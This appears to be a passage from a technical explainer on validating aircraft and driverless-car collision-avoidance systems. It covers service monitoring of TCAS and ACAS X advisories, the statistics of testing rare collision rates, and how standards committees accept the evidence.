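Liu and colleagues report "multiple test laps" and a variety of crashes consistent with their simulations, but they don't give the number of either. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. At Autoware's simulated crash rate of one per 332 miles, several crashes in a few laps of ordinary traffic would be very unlikely, so the virtual traffic was presumably more dangerous than normal. Estimating a crash rate from these tests would therefore require the importance-sampling weights as well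 as the crash count.

The Lincoln's laps can expose errors in the simulated steering, braking and computing delays, but they cannot show whether the virtual drivers behave like people, because the track test and the simulation use the same kind of traffic model. If that model makes virtual drivers run red lights too often, they will do so in the track test too.

### Monitoring advisories in service

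Service data can show what real pilots do. Whenever TCAS II or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a message describing the advisory and the other aircraft. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, describe how the FAA's monitoring programme uses these messages:

1. A radar on the ground interrogates the aircraft about every 4.6 seconds and receives the message while the advisory is active.
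2. Analysts remove the aircraft's address and the day of the month to protect the privacy of the crew and the operator.
3. They match the message with the radar tracks of both aircraft and interpolate the tracks to one position per second.
4. They store the type of advisory, the location, the speeds and the separation for later analysis.

Olszta and Olson studied 36,689 TCAS resolution advisories from five busy areas of the United States in 2008 and 2009. About two thirds occurred when aircraft passed with roughly 500 ft of vertical separation, which is normal between a flight under instrument rules and one under visual rules. TCAS was working as designed. Its vertical threshold is at least 600 ft, so it alerts in many of these safe passes. Katz and colleagues credit such monitoring with helping the ACAS X developers greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

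Monitoring has also led to changes in TCAS itself. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, monitoring and modelling by EUROCONTROL and the FAA led to two proposed changes to version 7.0. One, from 2004, corrected the reversal flaw exposed at Überlingen. Lincoln Laboratory and an FAA test centre then stress-tested the new logic in simulations.

An analyst can use the same messages to test a simulator directly, by running the TCAS logic on the recorded tracks and checking whether it produces the advisories that the aircraft broadcast. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II performance in European TMAs* (2009), a study of the airspace around airports, compares simulated and broadcast advisories by altitude, miss distance and timing. If the advisories do not match, the error may be in the logic, the sensor model or the reconstructed tracks, so the analyst has to examine individual encounters to find the cause.

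In its 2022 study of pilot compliance, EUROCONTROL notes that the recorded messages have no time stamp and that the radar data update only every four seconds. A simulated advisory can therefore be a few seconds early or late without the discrepancy being obvious. The analysts discarded corrupted or inconsistent messages and advisories that appeared in only one radar update.

That study covered more than nine million flight hours and found no advisories involving several threats at once. At the earlier European rate of one such case per 59,000 hours, there would have been about 150. The two studies may have defined these cases differently, and discarding inconsistent messages could have removed some, so the gap does not prove that either figure is wrong. Analysts therefore need to apply the same definitions and filters to simulated and recorded encounters before comparing them.

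A system that fails to alert sends no message, so analysts who looked only at broadcasts would miss the very close encounters in which ACAS Xa gives no resolution advisory. To find these encounters, they have to search the radar tracks for close passes and then check whether either aircraft broadcast an advisory.

### How long a predicted rate takes to test

Suppose a simulation predicts 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour for a new system, and 1,000 aircraft fly with it for a total of 3 million hours a year. If the prediction is right, the fleet will average one collision every 33 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million hours without a collision, which is 100 years of flying for this fleet. It would take four years even if every jet in the world used the system.

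An error in the prediction would also take a long time to detect. If the true rate is ten times the predicted rate, the fleet needs ten years to have a 95% chance of at least one collision. One collision in that time would not prove the prediction wrong, because the chance of at least one would be 26% even if the prediction were right.

More frequent events can test the model much sooner. This fleet would take three years to fly the nine million hours in EUROCONTROL's study. Those hours contained 1,084 encounters with a resolution advisory. The first row of the table uses that rate, and the other rates are invented.

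| Event | Predicted rate per flight hour | Expected in nine million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter with a resolution advisory | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,080 |
| Pass within 1,000 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically | 10⁻⁵ | 90 |
| NMAC | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 |
| Collision | 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 |

The sampling error is about 3% for the first row and 11% for the second. If radar showed 150 close passes instead of 90, the excess would be more than six standard errors, and the model would clearly be wrong, even though the fleet would probably still not have had a collision.

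A match in the first two rows is less conclusive. The predicted collision rate is a product:

collisions per hour = close passes per hour · *P*(NMAC | close pass) · *P*(collision | NMAC)

Counting close passes tests only the first factor. If a close pass leads to an NMAC ten times as often as the model predicts, the model can predict the right number of close passes and still predict a collision rate that is ten times too low. Counting NMACs would reveal this error, since about nine would occur in the three years instead of one. But radar altitudes rounded to 100 ft make it hard to tell an NMAC from a slightly wider pass, and the last factor would remain almost untested.

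A better precursor may be the behaviour that causes the failures. In the earlier example, nearly all of the controller's failures followed a rare manoeuvre by the other aircraft that the model gave a probability of 0.001. If the real probability is 0.003, 10,000 recorded encounters should contain about 30 of these manoeuvres instead of 10. EUROCONTROL found more than one million encounters in its nine million hours, so at that rate the example fleet would have 10,000 encounters in about 11 days. Analysts could then correct the manoeuvre's probability and recalculate the failure rate long before a failure happened. They would first have to know which manoeuvre to count, which they could learn, for example, from a search for likely failures.

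Monitoring records behaviour with the system in use, including how pilots respond to it. If analysts compare these recordings with simulated encounters in which every pilot complies, the counts may differ even if the encounter model is right. Analysts should simulate the same mix of equipment and pilot responses as in the recordings.

### Who accepts the evidence

Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, usually write the technical standard for a collision-avoidance system together. Katz and colleagues describe committees that include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. The designers regularly present simulation results on safety and alerting, and other organisations often evaluate the system independently. The committees publish the standard once they reach consensus.

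The standard includes the decision logic, written as pseudocode for TCAS and in the Julia programming language for ACAS X. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issue orders to manufacturers on how to implement it. A manufacturer also has to show that the equipment works safely when installed in a particular type of aircraft.

In March 2018, the joint committee for ACAS Xa opened its draft standard to six weeks of comments. The supporting material included performance measures for the latest version of the logic and a safety report from the FAA. But EASA needed an independent assessment, and a EUROCAE representative said that validation for Europe still had to take place. EUROCONTROL later supplied that evidence in the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which used European encounters and a different simulator and so also served as a check on the American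 results.

Driverless cars do not fit this process easily. Liu and colleagues consider established vehicle safety tests and standards inadequate for these cars because they focus on safety features, malfunctions or predetermined scenarios. They propose that independent testers without access to the car's software assess how it behaves in traffic.

Every manufacturer of ACAS Xa implements the same published logic, so flight hours from different airlines can count towards one body of evidence. Driving software differs between companies and can change with each update. The ten passes at Mcity apply to version 12.5.5 of Tesla's software, and a later version might brake differently in the same situations. After an update, testers would have to repeat the cases or show that the tested behaviour had not changed.
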